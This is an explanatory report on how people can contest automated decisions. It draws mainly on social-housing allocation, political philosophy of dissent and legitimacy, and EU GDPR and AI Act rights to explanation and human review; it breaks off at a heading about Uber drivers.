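# Dissent from automated decisions: how institutions let people object, and how disagreement survives systems built to find agreement

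## What it means to dissent from an automated process

Public authorities, employers, banks and online platforms use software to make decisions about people. Sometimes the software decides alone, and sometimes it supplies a score or a text that a person uses to decide. Both count here as automated processes. People dissent from such a process when they object openly, and with reasons, to an outcome or a rule that they are subject to or responsible for.

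The idea of dissent comes from politics, where it does more than fix individual mistakes. In *Can an algorithmic system produce dissent?*, the anthropologist Amrute describes it as the way a democracy widens both what it debates and who takes part in deciding. Whether people can still dissent in this way from an automated decision depends on practical matters, such as whether they can find out the reasons for it and whether the person they complain to can change anything.

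Social housing is a good example because it is scarce. Cardiff had around 10,000 households on its waiting list in early 2026 and had let between 1,248 and 1,680 homes a year over the previous three years, according to Nation.Cymru's *Consultation launched on plans to prioritise Cardiff's social housing for those most in need* (2026). Someone has to choose who gets a home, and that takes staff time. Newham council's head of AI told Jessel, in *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations*, that a prototype does in under three seconds what took caseworkers over three hours. The figure is the council's own, and the prototype had not yet reached live testing.

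Imagine a city with 10,000 households waiting for housing and 1,500 flats to let each year. Fifteen years ago its council decided that homes should go to the people who need them most, with some preference for long-standing residents. Software turns every application into a score. Households earn points for each bedroom they lack, for each year they have lived in the city, and for their risk of serious harm if they stay where they are, which a statistical model estimates from hospital records. The next suitable flat goes to the household with the highest score. After a few years residents notice who is moving in, and some object.

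### Four sources of disagreement

The software may misapply the rule. Suppose a programmer wrote code that counts children as part of a household only from their first birthday. A mother with newborn twins then gets no points for the bedroom they need, although the council's rule clearly gives her some. The remedy is to fix the code and rescore every household with a baby. Such mistakes are common. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes programmers who mistranslate a policy, and others who decide for themselves what a vague policy means, which amounts to making policy without authority. The harm can be severe. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years because of flawed software. Sometimes the fault is in how the database describes people. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms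 in Homelessness Research* (2024) recounts how one homelessness database let a single person stand for a whole family, so caseworkers struggled to justify a home with several bedrooms.

The software can also apply the rule perfectly when the rule measures the wrong thing. The council cares about harm, but nobody can measure that in advance, so its model predicts emergency hospital visits, which the city has records of. A man who is afraid of hospitals scores low however ill he is. Rechecking his file will not help him because everything in it is accurate, so the city has to redesign the measure.

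*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes an objection to a system in use in a US county. The system scores applicants from 1 to 10 on the predicted chance that, within twelve months, they will visit an emergency room more than four times, have a mental-health hospital stay funded by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or go to jail. The researchers used comic strips to explain the system's design to 21 people: four county workers, five staff of non-profit services, and twelve people who were or had been homeless. One county worker objected that a person who goes to the emergency room every week and then stops may have moved into a tent, and is probably in worse health than before. The study cannot show how common such objections are, because it had only 21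 participants and recruited them largely through staff and service providers, but it does show that people with no technical training can find the weak point in a model.

Los Angeles had a similar problem without any machine learning. Its housing system ranked people by their answers to a vulnerability questionnaire, and a score between 8 and 17 put them in the queue for permanent housing with support. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that white clients tended to score higher than others and that the score was a poor guide to how vulnerable a person was.

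An objection to a system's goal is easily mistaken for an objection to how it measures things. The textbook chapter gives the example of a healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs to choose whom to enrol in a care programme. It underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because they cost less than other patients who were equally sick. This is usually described as a poor choice of proxy for need, but if the healthcare system really wanted to cut costs, the proxy was a good one and the goal was the problem. In the county that Kuo and colleagues studied, one service provider raised a similar concern, that the score seemed to track financial cost to powerful institutions more than harm to people, and predicting hospital visits more accurately would not address it.

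Values can also change after a council has written them into a rule. When the invented city set up its scheme, most residents thought long residence should count for a lot. Fifteen years later, most of them think illness should come first. The software still carries out its instructions, and the hospital data may be excellent, but the rule needs revising. That is a job for whoever has the authority to make the rule, which the software team lacks.

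Cardiff's consultation illustrates what revision involves. The council proposed creating a new priority band for overcrowded households with disabilities or serious health conditions, raising to 25 the age up to which people of the same sex must share a bedroom, and counting extra downstairs rooms, such as parlours, as bedrooms. Under the last change, a family could stop being classed as overcrowded even though nothing in its home had changed. Officials attributed the review to the shortage of homes and the need to stay fair, so it is not proof that Cardiff's residents had changed their minds. The proposals went to the council's cabinet later in the year, when around 9,600 households were still waiting (Mansfield, 2026, *Housing allocation changes considered to prioritise those most in need*).

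Drift is a growing gap between what a system produces and what the community's values call for, and a change on either side can cause it. A worker in Kuo's county explained that the model had learned from people who phoned to ask for help, but outreach teams had since begun to find people who never phoned. Statisticians call this distribution shift, which means that the population a model scores no longer resembles the one it learned from. The county's values may not have changed in that time, so the remedy is redesign. If the residents' values had changed instead, the same gap would call for revision. A gap can also exist from the first day, without any drift, as it does for the mother with twins.

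An objection is hardest to resolve when it comes from a minority and the system does what most people want. Say the city defines a household as parents and their children, so grandparents have to apply for a flat of their own. Most residents approve, but some families believe a home should include three generations. They make their case, the council asks everyone again, and the majority gives the same answer. The code and the measure are both right, and the majority's values have not changed, so the council can only accommodate the families. It can exempt them, provide a few larger flats under a separate rule, or at least record that they disagreed and why.

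People who share a hardship may disagree among themselves too. When Kuo's participants learned that the model leaves out race, a service provider asked how the county could call it equitable. Several homeless participants wanted race left out, including an African American participant who said that everybody has their battles. Others rejected the whole idea of ranking people for housing, so no choice of model would satisfy everyone.

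### Why the remedies do not substitute for one another

These objections are easier to tell apart with some notation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) compares three decisions about the same person. In a housing case, let $y = 1$ if a household would come to serious harm without a home, and $y = 0$ otherwise.

- With perfect knowledge the city would offer a home exactly when $y = 1$.
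- In practice it knows only some facts $x$, so the best it can do is to offer a home when the true probability of harm given those facts, $p(x)$, exceeds a cut-off $\tau$. (In a queue, the cut-off sits wherever the flats run out.)
- What it actually does is offer a home when $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, where $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate and $\tilde{x}$ is whatever the file contains.

The third decision differs from the second when the file contains a wrong entry or the estimate is bad. An applicant can challenge either error by holding the city to its own standards, and so can someone with evidence, missing from the file, that they are in danger. These challenges assume that $y$ is the right thing to care about and $\tau$ the right place to draw the line. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute those choices too, but deliberately leave such disputes aside. The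 families with grandparents have a dispute of this kind, because their score would stay the same even if the city recomputed it with flawless data and a perfect model. A public consultation about newborn twins would be just as unhelpful, since it would take months to settle what a programmer could fix in an afternoon.

### What looks like dissent and is not

A bug report describes how software fails to work as its makers intended, and a tester with no stake in the outcome can file one. The report becomes dissent when someone responsible for the outcome, or affected by it, objects to that outcome. For example, a family applying for housing might object that the institution's own rule ranks them higher than the software did.

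Some objections express only disappointment. In the invented city, 8,500 households would go without a flat every year under any rule, so "I should have got it" is not a reason to reconsider. But people who lose out can also have legitimate objections, and real cases tend to mix the two. Carmen Castro Guallichico, who lives in a two-bedroom flat in London with her husband and four sons, took Southwark Council to the High Court after her family moved down its waiting list. She argued that the council had breached its own procedure, that nobody could tell how it used its discretion, and that the process disadvantaged disabled people. According to Inside Housing's *High Court judge dismisses claim against London council over allocation policy*, the judge rejected all three claims and found that the scheme was working as the policy stated. Judges also found no unlawful discrimination in the points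 system that a disabled family challenged in West Dunbartonshire, according to Scottish Housing News' *Court rejects damp-hit tenant's bid to be rehoused, says council's points system was fair*. Residents can still think a rule is bad after a court finds that the council acted lawfully.

Dissent covers both contesting a decision already made and asking whether anyone should use the model at all. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish these from recourse, where an applicant asks how to score better next time. They note that recourse takes the decision as sound.

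Sabotage and departure are harder to separate from dissent, because people often resort to them when nobody listens. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collected 96 cases of people responding to harm from algorithms, with 169 separate responses. Some people appealed, sued or held press conferences. Others slashed the tyres of self-driving cars, unplugged cameras, fed a system false data or left. The paper treats many of these responses as ways to put pressure on whoever runs the system, and they can be. Dissent, as defined more narrowly here, is an open objection with reasons that someone could answer. A resident who secretly alters her hospital record may get a flat, but the council learns nothing about its rule. A resident who gives up and rents privately stops pressing her objection. A boycott with a public list of demands is both departure and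 dissent, but it is more useful to customers than to housing applicants, who usually can't turn to another council.

### What automation changes

Human officials also misapply rules and choose bad measures. What is new about an automated process depends partly on what the city has automated. If it has put a written points rule into code, residents can compare the code with the rule. If it has trained a model to copy officers' past decisions, there may be no written rule to compare the model with. If it predicts an outcome and ranks people by it, the council has at least had to name the outcome, though the weights come from the data. The invented city combines written points with a prediction.

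It also matters whether a person makes the final decision. In a fully automated version, the applicant with the top score gets the flat. In an AI-assisted version, an officer sees the score and then chooses. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) describes case managers in Los Angeles using scores in a similar way, to decide which kind of housing to match a person with. An officer can misuse a good prediction or correct for a bad one. Huang and Grote point out that the officer's involvement can complicate objecting, because the applicant has to understand what the officer made of the score as well as the score itself.

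Automation most obviously changes the scale of a mistake. An officer who forgets about babies harms only the families whose cases she handles, and a colleague may get it right. The same mistake in code affects every family with a baby on the same night. Consistency is valuable because two identical households should get the same answer whichever officer they meet, but it doesn't make a senseless rule sensible. It does mean that one successful objection can correct the mistake for every affected family, if the city rescores them.

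Front-desk staff also have less discretion, because software has room only for the facts its designers expected. The textbook chapter describes an assessor completing a form to decide how much home care a person should get from the state. One field was for foot problems, and the assessor entered "none" because the person was an amputee. A human with the power to depart from the form would have seen at once that this was absurd.

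When a decision is automated, the reasons for it become harder to get, sometimes on purpose. A worker in Kuo's county, who used the scoring system daily, said the developers' message to staff was "don't ask what's in the sausage". People also withhold reasons without software. In Gibraltar, the housing authority maintained that its human allocation committee did not have to give reasons, because applicants might learn from them how to manipulate their circumstances. Gibraltar Chronicle's *Ombudsman Reports* describes the case of a divorced father who could not find out why the committee would not treat him as homeless. The textbook chapter cites research on US housing authorities that rank veterans above households with rents they can barely afford, and rarely explain why. Automation can help here, because an authority that had to give a model an explicit target would find it harder to leave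 that choice unexplained.

Finally, it may be impossible to say who made the decision. The councillors voted fifteen years ago, a contractor built the model, a programmer wrote the household count, and the officer at the desk only reads out the result. Each can say that another was responsible. A worker in Kuo's county said "we're both helpless in that situation" about telling people that their score qualified them for nothing.

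### Who can object, and when

An applicant can object once she receives a score or a refusal, usually knowing only her own case. Staff can object before a decision takes effect, and they see enough cases to notice recurring problems. A group of residents can object when individual complaints form a pattern, or when the council reopens the rule. A minority has its best chance while the council is still writing the rule; after the vote, it depends on whatever exemptions, vetoes or records the council has agreed to keep.

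Most formal channels for dissent open only after a system is in use. Amrute objects that the usual accountability procedures, such as audits, start at that point and leave people to accept, adjust or refuse the system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that contestation, meaning a formal challenge that obliges someone to reconsider, should also feed back into how institutions write their rules. The county Kuo studied once had something similar. A service provider recalled that providers could discuss, at least once a year, which questions belonged in the old housing questionnaire. Those discussions stopped after the county switched to the model.

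## When dissent is legitimate

A council can't reopen its rules for everyone who dislikes a result, so it needs a way to tell which objections it must answer. In this report, an objection is legitimate when the institution owes the objector a reasoned reply, and a change if the objection proves correct. A legitimate objection can still be mistaken, so families who want homes for three generations may be entitled to a hearing and still lose.

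### Dissent as a check on error

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill starts from the fact that people who silence an opinion may be wrong about it. When they stop others from hearing the opposing case, they treat their own certainty as proof. He thought decent people did this as readily as bad ones, and he believed the judges who condemned Socrates honestly found him guilty. An unpopular opinion may also be partly true, and supply what the popular one leaves out. Even if the popular opinion is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged forget the grounds for it, and eventually what it means. A housing officer who has never had to defend the points for long residence may not know why those points exist.

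Mill took seriously the objection that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on judgements that might be wrong, so they may suppress a dangerous doctrine on the same basis. He answered that we may presume an opinion true when everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, but not in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. We are entitled to act on an opinion only because people are free to contradict it. By that reasoning, the invented city may let its software allocate flats tonight, as long as people can find out what the software does and try to show that it is wrong. If the city keeps the formula secret, it loses that entitlement, even if the formula is good.

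The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Why Societies Need Dissent*, examines why groups go wrong even when nobody censors them. One cause is the informational cascade, in which people sensibly follow those who spoke before them. Suppose 25 housing officers say in turn, in front of one another, whether the hospital-visit measure works. Before they look, yes and no are equally likely. Each officer has seen different cases, which point her to the right answer two times in three. The first two say what their own cases suggest. If both say yes, a third officer whose cases suggest no has two pieces of evidence against her one, so she agrees with them. Everyone after her is in the same position and learns nothing from her answer. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the next pair. Both members of a pair are right with probability 4/9 and both are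 wrong with probability 1/9, so the officers settle on the wrong answer with a probability of about

$$\frac{1/9}{1/9 + 4/9} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

If all 25 officers had written down what their own cases suggested before anyone spoke, the majority would have been wrong only about 4% of the time. They already had this information, but acting reasonably led them to withhold it.

People also keep quiet because they want others to think well of them. Sunstein's earlier paper *Conformity and Dissent* (2002) points out that dissenters often benefit society while harming their own interests, which suggests that groups will usually get less dissent than they need. He thinks conformity can be sensible, since what other people do is often good evidence of what to do. But he told the Los Angeles Review of Books that companies, churches and governments all need the information that nonconformists bring.

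Both writers value dissenters largely for what they reveal, which limits the argument. The families with grandparents have already explained their objection, and the majority understood it and disagreed, so objecting again may reveal nothing new. Mill would still want the council to listen, because he thought a minority view tends to represent interests that are getting less than their share. That is a good reason to hear the families, but it doesn't give them a claim against the council.

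### Power, and the need to decide

Philip Pettit offered a basis for such a claim in *Republicanism* (1997). He argued that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do, as with a slave whose master is kind. He thought power becomes acceptable when its holder must take account of the interests and opinions of the people under it, and that their ability to contest decisions does more to ensure this than their past consent. To contest a decision, they need reasons they can challenge, a channel for challenging them, and a forum that gives them a proper hearing. Housing scores that nobody can contest would fail this test even if they were all accurate.

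Publishing the formula wouldn't be enough either. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that transparency is meaningful only when it lets people act on what they understand.

*Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes Pettit's "tough luck" test, under which authority is legitimate even if objectors lose, as long as they can put the decision down to bad luck. The test suits a household that narrowly misses a flat under a fair rule, but it works less well for deep moral conflicts. Rubel and colleagues doubt that any political procedure could console the losing side over abortion, and a family that regards caring for grandparents at home as a religious duty may not see the council's refusal as bad luck.

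Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999), by contrast, starts from the fact that people disagree in good faith about justice itself but still need common decisions, such as who gets the flats. A majority vote gives every person's view the same weight, so Waldron thought its result has a claim even on those who voted against it. A voter on the losing side who assumes that the majority must be ignorant or selfish denies them the respect she wants for herself.

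Waldron's argument conflicts with Pettit's view of the forum. If a tribunal of three can strike out the council's definition of a household, three people's judgement replaces that of thousands. The conflict is smaller if the tribunal can make the council reconsider and explain itself but can't write the rule. Waldron's argument also protects only decisions that people, or those they elected, actually made. Nobody voted to ignore babies until their first birthday, and probably few residents knew that hospital visits would be used to measure harm.

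### Why acceptance is not enough

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. The idea has since inspired software that drafts statements for divided groups. Because the standard is whether people could agree in such a discussion, a poll in which 90% of residents approve of a rule doesn't make it valid. The other 10% may have reasons that nobody has answered, or may never have had a chance to speak. A dissenter can therefore accept Habermas's standard and use it against an existing consensus.

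Chantal Mouffe rejected the standard in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), arguing that every consensus is a temporary settlement backed by power and always excludes someone, however fair the discussion. She concluded that democracies should expect permanent conflict and try to keep it between adversaries who accept each other's right to keep opposing them.

Habermas and Mouffe disagree about what it means when an objection survives a long and fair debate. Habermas would take it as a sign that the justification is incomplete, while Mouffe would expect it. Each view has a practical weakness. Habermas's test depends on what people would agree to in conditions that never quite exist, and whoever runs the consultation will be tempted to decide that for them. Mouffe gives a council good reason to distrust unanimity, but if every settlement excludes someone, exclusion alone can't show which settlements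 the council should change. The families with grandparents can draw on both views. They can ask whether the council answered their reasons and, even if it did, ask it to treat the matter as open.

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that automated systems make it particularly easy to mistake acceptance for legitimacy. They define legitimacy as a relation between the people who hold power through a system and the people subject to it. The relation is legitimate when it meets the conditions that make such power morally permissible. Social scientists, following Max Weber, often use the word to mean the public's belief that an authority is entitled to its power. That belief can be mistaken. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron were all respected until the public learned what they had done.

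The gap is likely to be wider with software, because people stop questioning systems they deal with every day, they tend to think of computers as objective, and private owners often keep the workings secret. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public opinion is a rough guide to legitimacy and can push institutions to behave better, but they object to treating it as the test.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that good performance doesn't make power legitimate. Someone with an excellent investment record might manage a friend's money better than the friend does, but that doesn't entitle them to take it over. Fairness and accuracy concern how power is used, not who should have it. Consent could settle who should have it, but an applicant for social housing can't meaningfully consent to a system she doesn't understand and can't avoid. Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation,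 in which people have equal influence over who holds power and within what limits, and can contest what representatives decide.

They don't claim that every automated system is illegitimate, and they assume that a body with an existing legitimate power can keep using it. Only a new relation of power needs fresh authority, as when a contractor starts making choices the council used to make. They also accept that authorisation comes in degrees, since no democracy gives people fully equal influence. A council therefore can't use their paper to determine how much influence residents need before its system is legitimate enough.

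### If the community decides what is right, can a reformer be right?

If acceptance doesn't make a rule right, something else must, and people who think communities create morality find it hard to say what. On the simplest form of relativism, a rule is right in a community exactly when the community currently accepts it. Suppose a city accepts that unmarried couples should never get family housing, and one resident says this is wrong. The rule is right by definition, so anyone can know she is mistaken without hearing her reasons. Her claim becomes true once she persuades enough people. Nobody could call the change an improvement, because each rule was right while the city accepted it.

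A moral realist avoids this by holding that some things are right or wrong whatever people accept. The resident can then be right even if no one agrees with her, but she still has to show it. The philosopher Fabienne Peter, whom Rubel and colleagues discuss, argues that moral facts can guide politics only through people's beliefs about them, and that the evidence won't settle who is correct on most political decisions. Peter concludes that a decision should follow the moral facts where people can establish them, and otherwise judge fairly between their conflicting claims. Rubel and colleagues want to keep those two grounds separate, because a policy can win a vote and still be illegitimate.

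Relativists' most useful reply is that communities hold values as well as rules, and the two can conflict. If the city also believes that it should house children securely whoever their parents are, the resident can argue that the marriage rule conflicts with the city's own commitment, without appealing to an outside standard. Most objections to the housing software work like this, since the council already says it cares about need.

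A relativist can also redefine "right" as what the community would accept if it knew the facts and had heard from everyone. Current opinion is then only evidence of what is right, so a lone reformer can be right before the community agrees. But someone has to decide what counts as a proper hearing, and if that standard doesn't depend on what the community accepts, the relativist has accepted at least one standard of the kind she wanted to avoid.

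Gilbert Harman described morality as an implicit agreement that people keep renegotiating. On this view, the resident may be proposing a change to the agreement more than reporting a fact. The view fits what reformers do, but it favours people who have something to bargain with, and homeless people have very little.

Whether a reformer may object also doesn't depend on whether she is right. A community's standards can include a rule that members may challenge its other standards. A relativist who thinks the resident is mistaken about marriage can still think the council owes her an answer. Relativists can accept Stone and Mittelstadt's argument for a similar reason, since they say that the conditions for legitimate power might be socially constructed. Residents could create the standard that power over them must be open to challenge and still be wrong in believing that the housing system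 meets it.

These replies fail in a community whose deepest values are the problem and which has no tradition of allowing objections. A relativist can say she would like such a community to change, but she can't say it is mistaken, because that requires a standard beyond what the community accepts. A council that says it cares about need and fairness doesn't have to settle the metaethics, because objectors can hold it to those values.

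### Five criteria

John Rawls set out conditions for a more drastic kind of dissent, civil disobedience. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. He thought it justified in a nearly just society when the injustice is substantial and clear, ordinary appeals have failed, and other groups with equally strong cases could also act without harming the whole constitution. He thought protesters should act openly and accept the legal consequences, to show that they are sincere and still respect the law as a whole.

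Someone who objects to a housing score breaks no law and shouldn't have to meet conditions this strict. But the reasons behind them, together with the arguments above, support five more modest criteria. They determine when an institution owes someone a reply. They don't determine who may speak, since on Mill's argument everyone may. (A council that wants to mark a rule as contested in its own text needs further criteria.)

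The objector should give reasons, because a bare refusal is of little use in Mill's search for error or in Pettit's forum. Rawls adds that the reasons should appeal to a conception of justice that others share, and can't rest on self-interest alone. Plain words are enough, since an applicant can't refer to a formula that the council hasn't shown her.

A dissenter should object in good faith, meaning that she believes what she says and would accept the same argument if she and her opponents changed places. Rawls uses a similar test of reciprocity. Institutions should be slow to decide that someone is acting in bad faith, because, as Mill noticed, people constantly misrepresent their opponents in perfect sincerity, and those who hold the prevailing opinion readily accuse dissenters of bad character.

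A dissenter should have a real stake in the decision, either because she is subject to it or because she is responsible for it. This follows from Pettit's concern with people under power. An officer who has to apply a rule she thinks is wrong also has such a stake.

An objector's demands should respect other people's rights. She demands an answer as an equal, so she can't use that demand to deny someone else's equal standing.

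The dissenter should also comply in the meantime, unless the harm is grave. An applicant complies by letting the allocation go ahead and not falsifying her records, and an officer by applying the rule while she argues against it. Waldron's point about common decisions supports this, as does Rawls's view that, up to a point, having the law settled matters more than having it settled correctly. Rawls also thought economic policies such as taxes were usually poor targets for civil disobedience because it is hard to tell whether they are unjust, and most arguments about housing points are similar. But he held that a soldier need not carry out an inherently evil order while waiting for an appeal. Similarly, a housing officer need not send a woman back to a violent partner because a score puts her below the line.

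### Three cases

The man whose home-care assessment recorded no foot problems because he was an amputee would have a legitimate objection if that entry reduced his hours of care. He could write to the agency that someone with no feet needs at least as much help as someone with sore feet, and he would almost certainly be correct. He would be giving a reason the agency already accepts, he would obviously be affected, and he would be taking nothing that belongs to anyone else. If he couldn't wash or eat safely without the lost hours, the harm would be grave enough that the agency should restore them while it reconsiders.

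The families with grandparents also meet the criteria. They explain why the household rule excludes them, they would support exemptions for people who live in other ways, and they keep applying for separate flats under the rule they dislike. The council owes them a reasoned answer even though nobody has made a factual mistake, but it doesn't have to grant their request. If larger flats for them would mean fewer homes for people in danger, the council can refuse and give that reason.

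Suppose a group of long-standing residents asks the city to stop housing members of a religious minority, and to have the software screen applicants by surname. They are sincere, campaign openly, give their reasons and obey the current rule, and some have a stake because they are on the waiting list. Their objection fails because it asks the city to deny other people equal standing, and because they would never accept the same treatment themselves. Rawls discusses people like this, who appeal to a principle of equal liberty that they would abolish if they could. He thought a just society should tolerate them as far as its own safety allows, but that they can't expect their appeal to move the majority. The city shouldn't silence these residents, but it needn't reopen the rule. If some of them also complain that long-standing residents wait too long, the city should answer that objection separately.

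### Equal treatment, expertise and obstruction

Objecting takes time and confidence, so a city that gives way to objectors may favour people who write good letters. This is a serious worry because consistency is a main attraction of software. But a city that refused all objections to stay consistent would keep its bad rules too. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes, a consistent method with no good reason behind it.

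It is better to apply a successful objection to everyone it fits. Rawls held that if one minority is justified in protesting, so is any other in relevantly similar circumstances. If the council finds larger flats for families with grandparents, it should do the same for a household that looks after a disabled uncle and never complained. The council has to look for such households, which takes work.

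Others object that residents don't know enough to judge a statistical model. Stone and Mittelstadt reply with the example of insurance. Parliament and regulators decide who may sell it and forbid certain kinds of discrimination, and insurers then set the premiums. In the same way, residents can decide whether homes should go to the people in most danger, and leave statisticians to work out how to estimate danger.

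The division isn't perfectly clean, because a technical choice can contain a moral one, as the choice of hospital visits did. Expertise still matters. Joseph Raz, whose view Rubel and colleagues describe, held that authority is justified when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. A tourist on a wildlife tour, for example, does well to leave when the guide says so. A statistician may have that kind of authority over whether a model predicts hospital visits accurately, but not over whether hospital visits are what the city should care about. Even on technical questions, Mill would say, people have good reason to rely on her judgement only if she keeps it open to criticism.

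The last worry is that if every household that missed out could halt the allocation, the flats would stand empty. The rule about complying in the meantime mostly prevents this, because the council must reconsider after an objection but can still act. An exception for grave harm affects only one household's case. The council can also give one full answer to everyone who raises the same point, and it need not answer again until somebody brings a new reason or the circumstances change. Rawls worried that too many protests at once could drown one another out, and he suggested that minorities coordinate. Objectors to a housing rule can do this far more easily, by signing a single complaint.

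Waiting still harms the objector. A family that follows the rules and wins after eight months has spent that time in the wrong home, and other people now live in the flat it should have had. The council shouldn't move those tenants out, because they did nothing wrong, but it can offer the family the next suitable flat.

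## Challenging a single decision

Someone who thinks an automated decision about her is wrong can usually ask the institution to look at it again. A complete challenge has six steps. The institution tells her about the decision and explains it. She gives her side, a person with authority to change the decision reviews it, and the institution tells her the outcome and the reasons for it. If she is still dissatisfied, she can appeal to someone outside the institution.

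The mother of newborn twins should have an easy case, because the invented city's own rule gives her points that the software left out. If the city is in the European Union, her main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, people must be able to contest the decision, give their point of view and have a human intervene. A council would most likely rely on a law. Because the invented city's model uses health data from hospital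 records, the city would also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The word "solely" lets institutions avoid the rule by having a person sign off each result and saying that the person decided. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

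The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency wouldn't have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that institutions must obey whether or not anyone complains.

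This reasoning could help the mother if an officer looks at the score before choosing a household. If officers almost always choose the household with the highest score, she can argue that the score decided the matter. An officer's involvement alone is weak evidence that a person decided, because staff often follow what software recommends. The city could reply that the Court was dealing with separate companies, each of which could blame the other, whereas a council is responsible for both the score and the choice. If officers often depart from the ranking, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. She could still ask to see her data and have mistakes corrected, and she would keep any right of appeal under housing law.

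### Finding out what happened

The GDPR requires institutions to tell people about automated decisions of this kind, and to give meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences. But nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention, according to survey research by the Dutch data protection authority described in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

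A notice can also be accurate but too general to help. The mother needs an explanation of her own case. If the notice says only that the city considers household size, which is true, she has no reason to suspect that the software left out her twins.

The Court of Justice set out what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to pay. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. Her attempt to have it enforced took the case to the Court of Justice. When that court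 ruled, more than five years after she had won in Austria, she still didn't know why the operator had turned her down.

The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had applied to her data, since people who don't understand a decision can't contest it effectively. The company must explain, in terms she can follow, which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the computation isn't enough. If the company believes a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

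This could help the mother at once, because a line in the city's answer recording that her household has one member would show her the mistake. But the Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in her data would have changed the result, and how useful that is depends on which change the city chooses. If the city writes that she would have got a flat after three more years of residence, she learns nothing about the mistake. She would have everything she needs to contest the decision if the city told her instead that she would have scored higher had her twins been a year old. The answer about residence offers only recourse, in Huang and Grote's sense, and a city that doesn't know about the bug could easily send it.

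The phone customer may also need to check that an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the company's account. Where such checking would expose other people's data or trade secrets, the Court of Justice left it largely to regulators and courts. This protects third parties, but the customer has to rely on an official having the time and skill to check.

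The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that applies even when software didn't make the decision alone. Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation to explain the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects her, and the main elements of that decision. High-risk uses, listed in Annex III, include recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public assistance. Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a review of the decision. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act complain to the authority that enforces it, but a complaint doesn't oblige the authority to reopen the complainant's case.

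The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't appear to cover Articles 85 and 86, which are in a different chapter that was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 can therefore expect a dispute about whether it applies yet.

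### Being heard by someone who can change the result

The mother needs a way to submit her argument and her twins' birth certificates. If the city gives her only a button marked "request review", the reviewer will have the same file the software had. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that the appeal systems of Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence. Platforms that fall short on appeals risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

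The reviewer must then be able to change the decision. In draft guidance of March 2025, the Dutch authority argued that a human assessor must have real power to overrule the software and must use that power when the case calls for it. The National Law Review advises companies that routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to satisfy Article 22. In the mother's case, a reviewer who only reruns the software will get the same wrong score. The reviewer has to compare her household with the written rule and be able to enter the right number.

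Under the GDPR, the city must normally tell her within a month what it has done about her request, though it can take two more months if the request is complex. If it refuses to act, it must give reasons and tell her that she can complain to the regulator or go to court. The regulation is less explicit about what the city must tell her if a reviewer looks again and confirms the result. From a one-line confirmation, she could not tell whether anyone had considered the birth certificates, or what to argue next.

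### The drivers who challenged Uber

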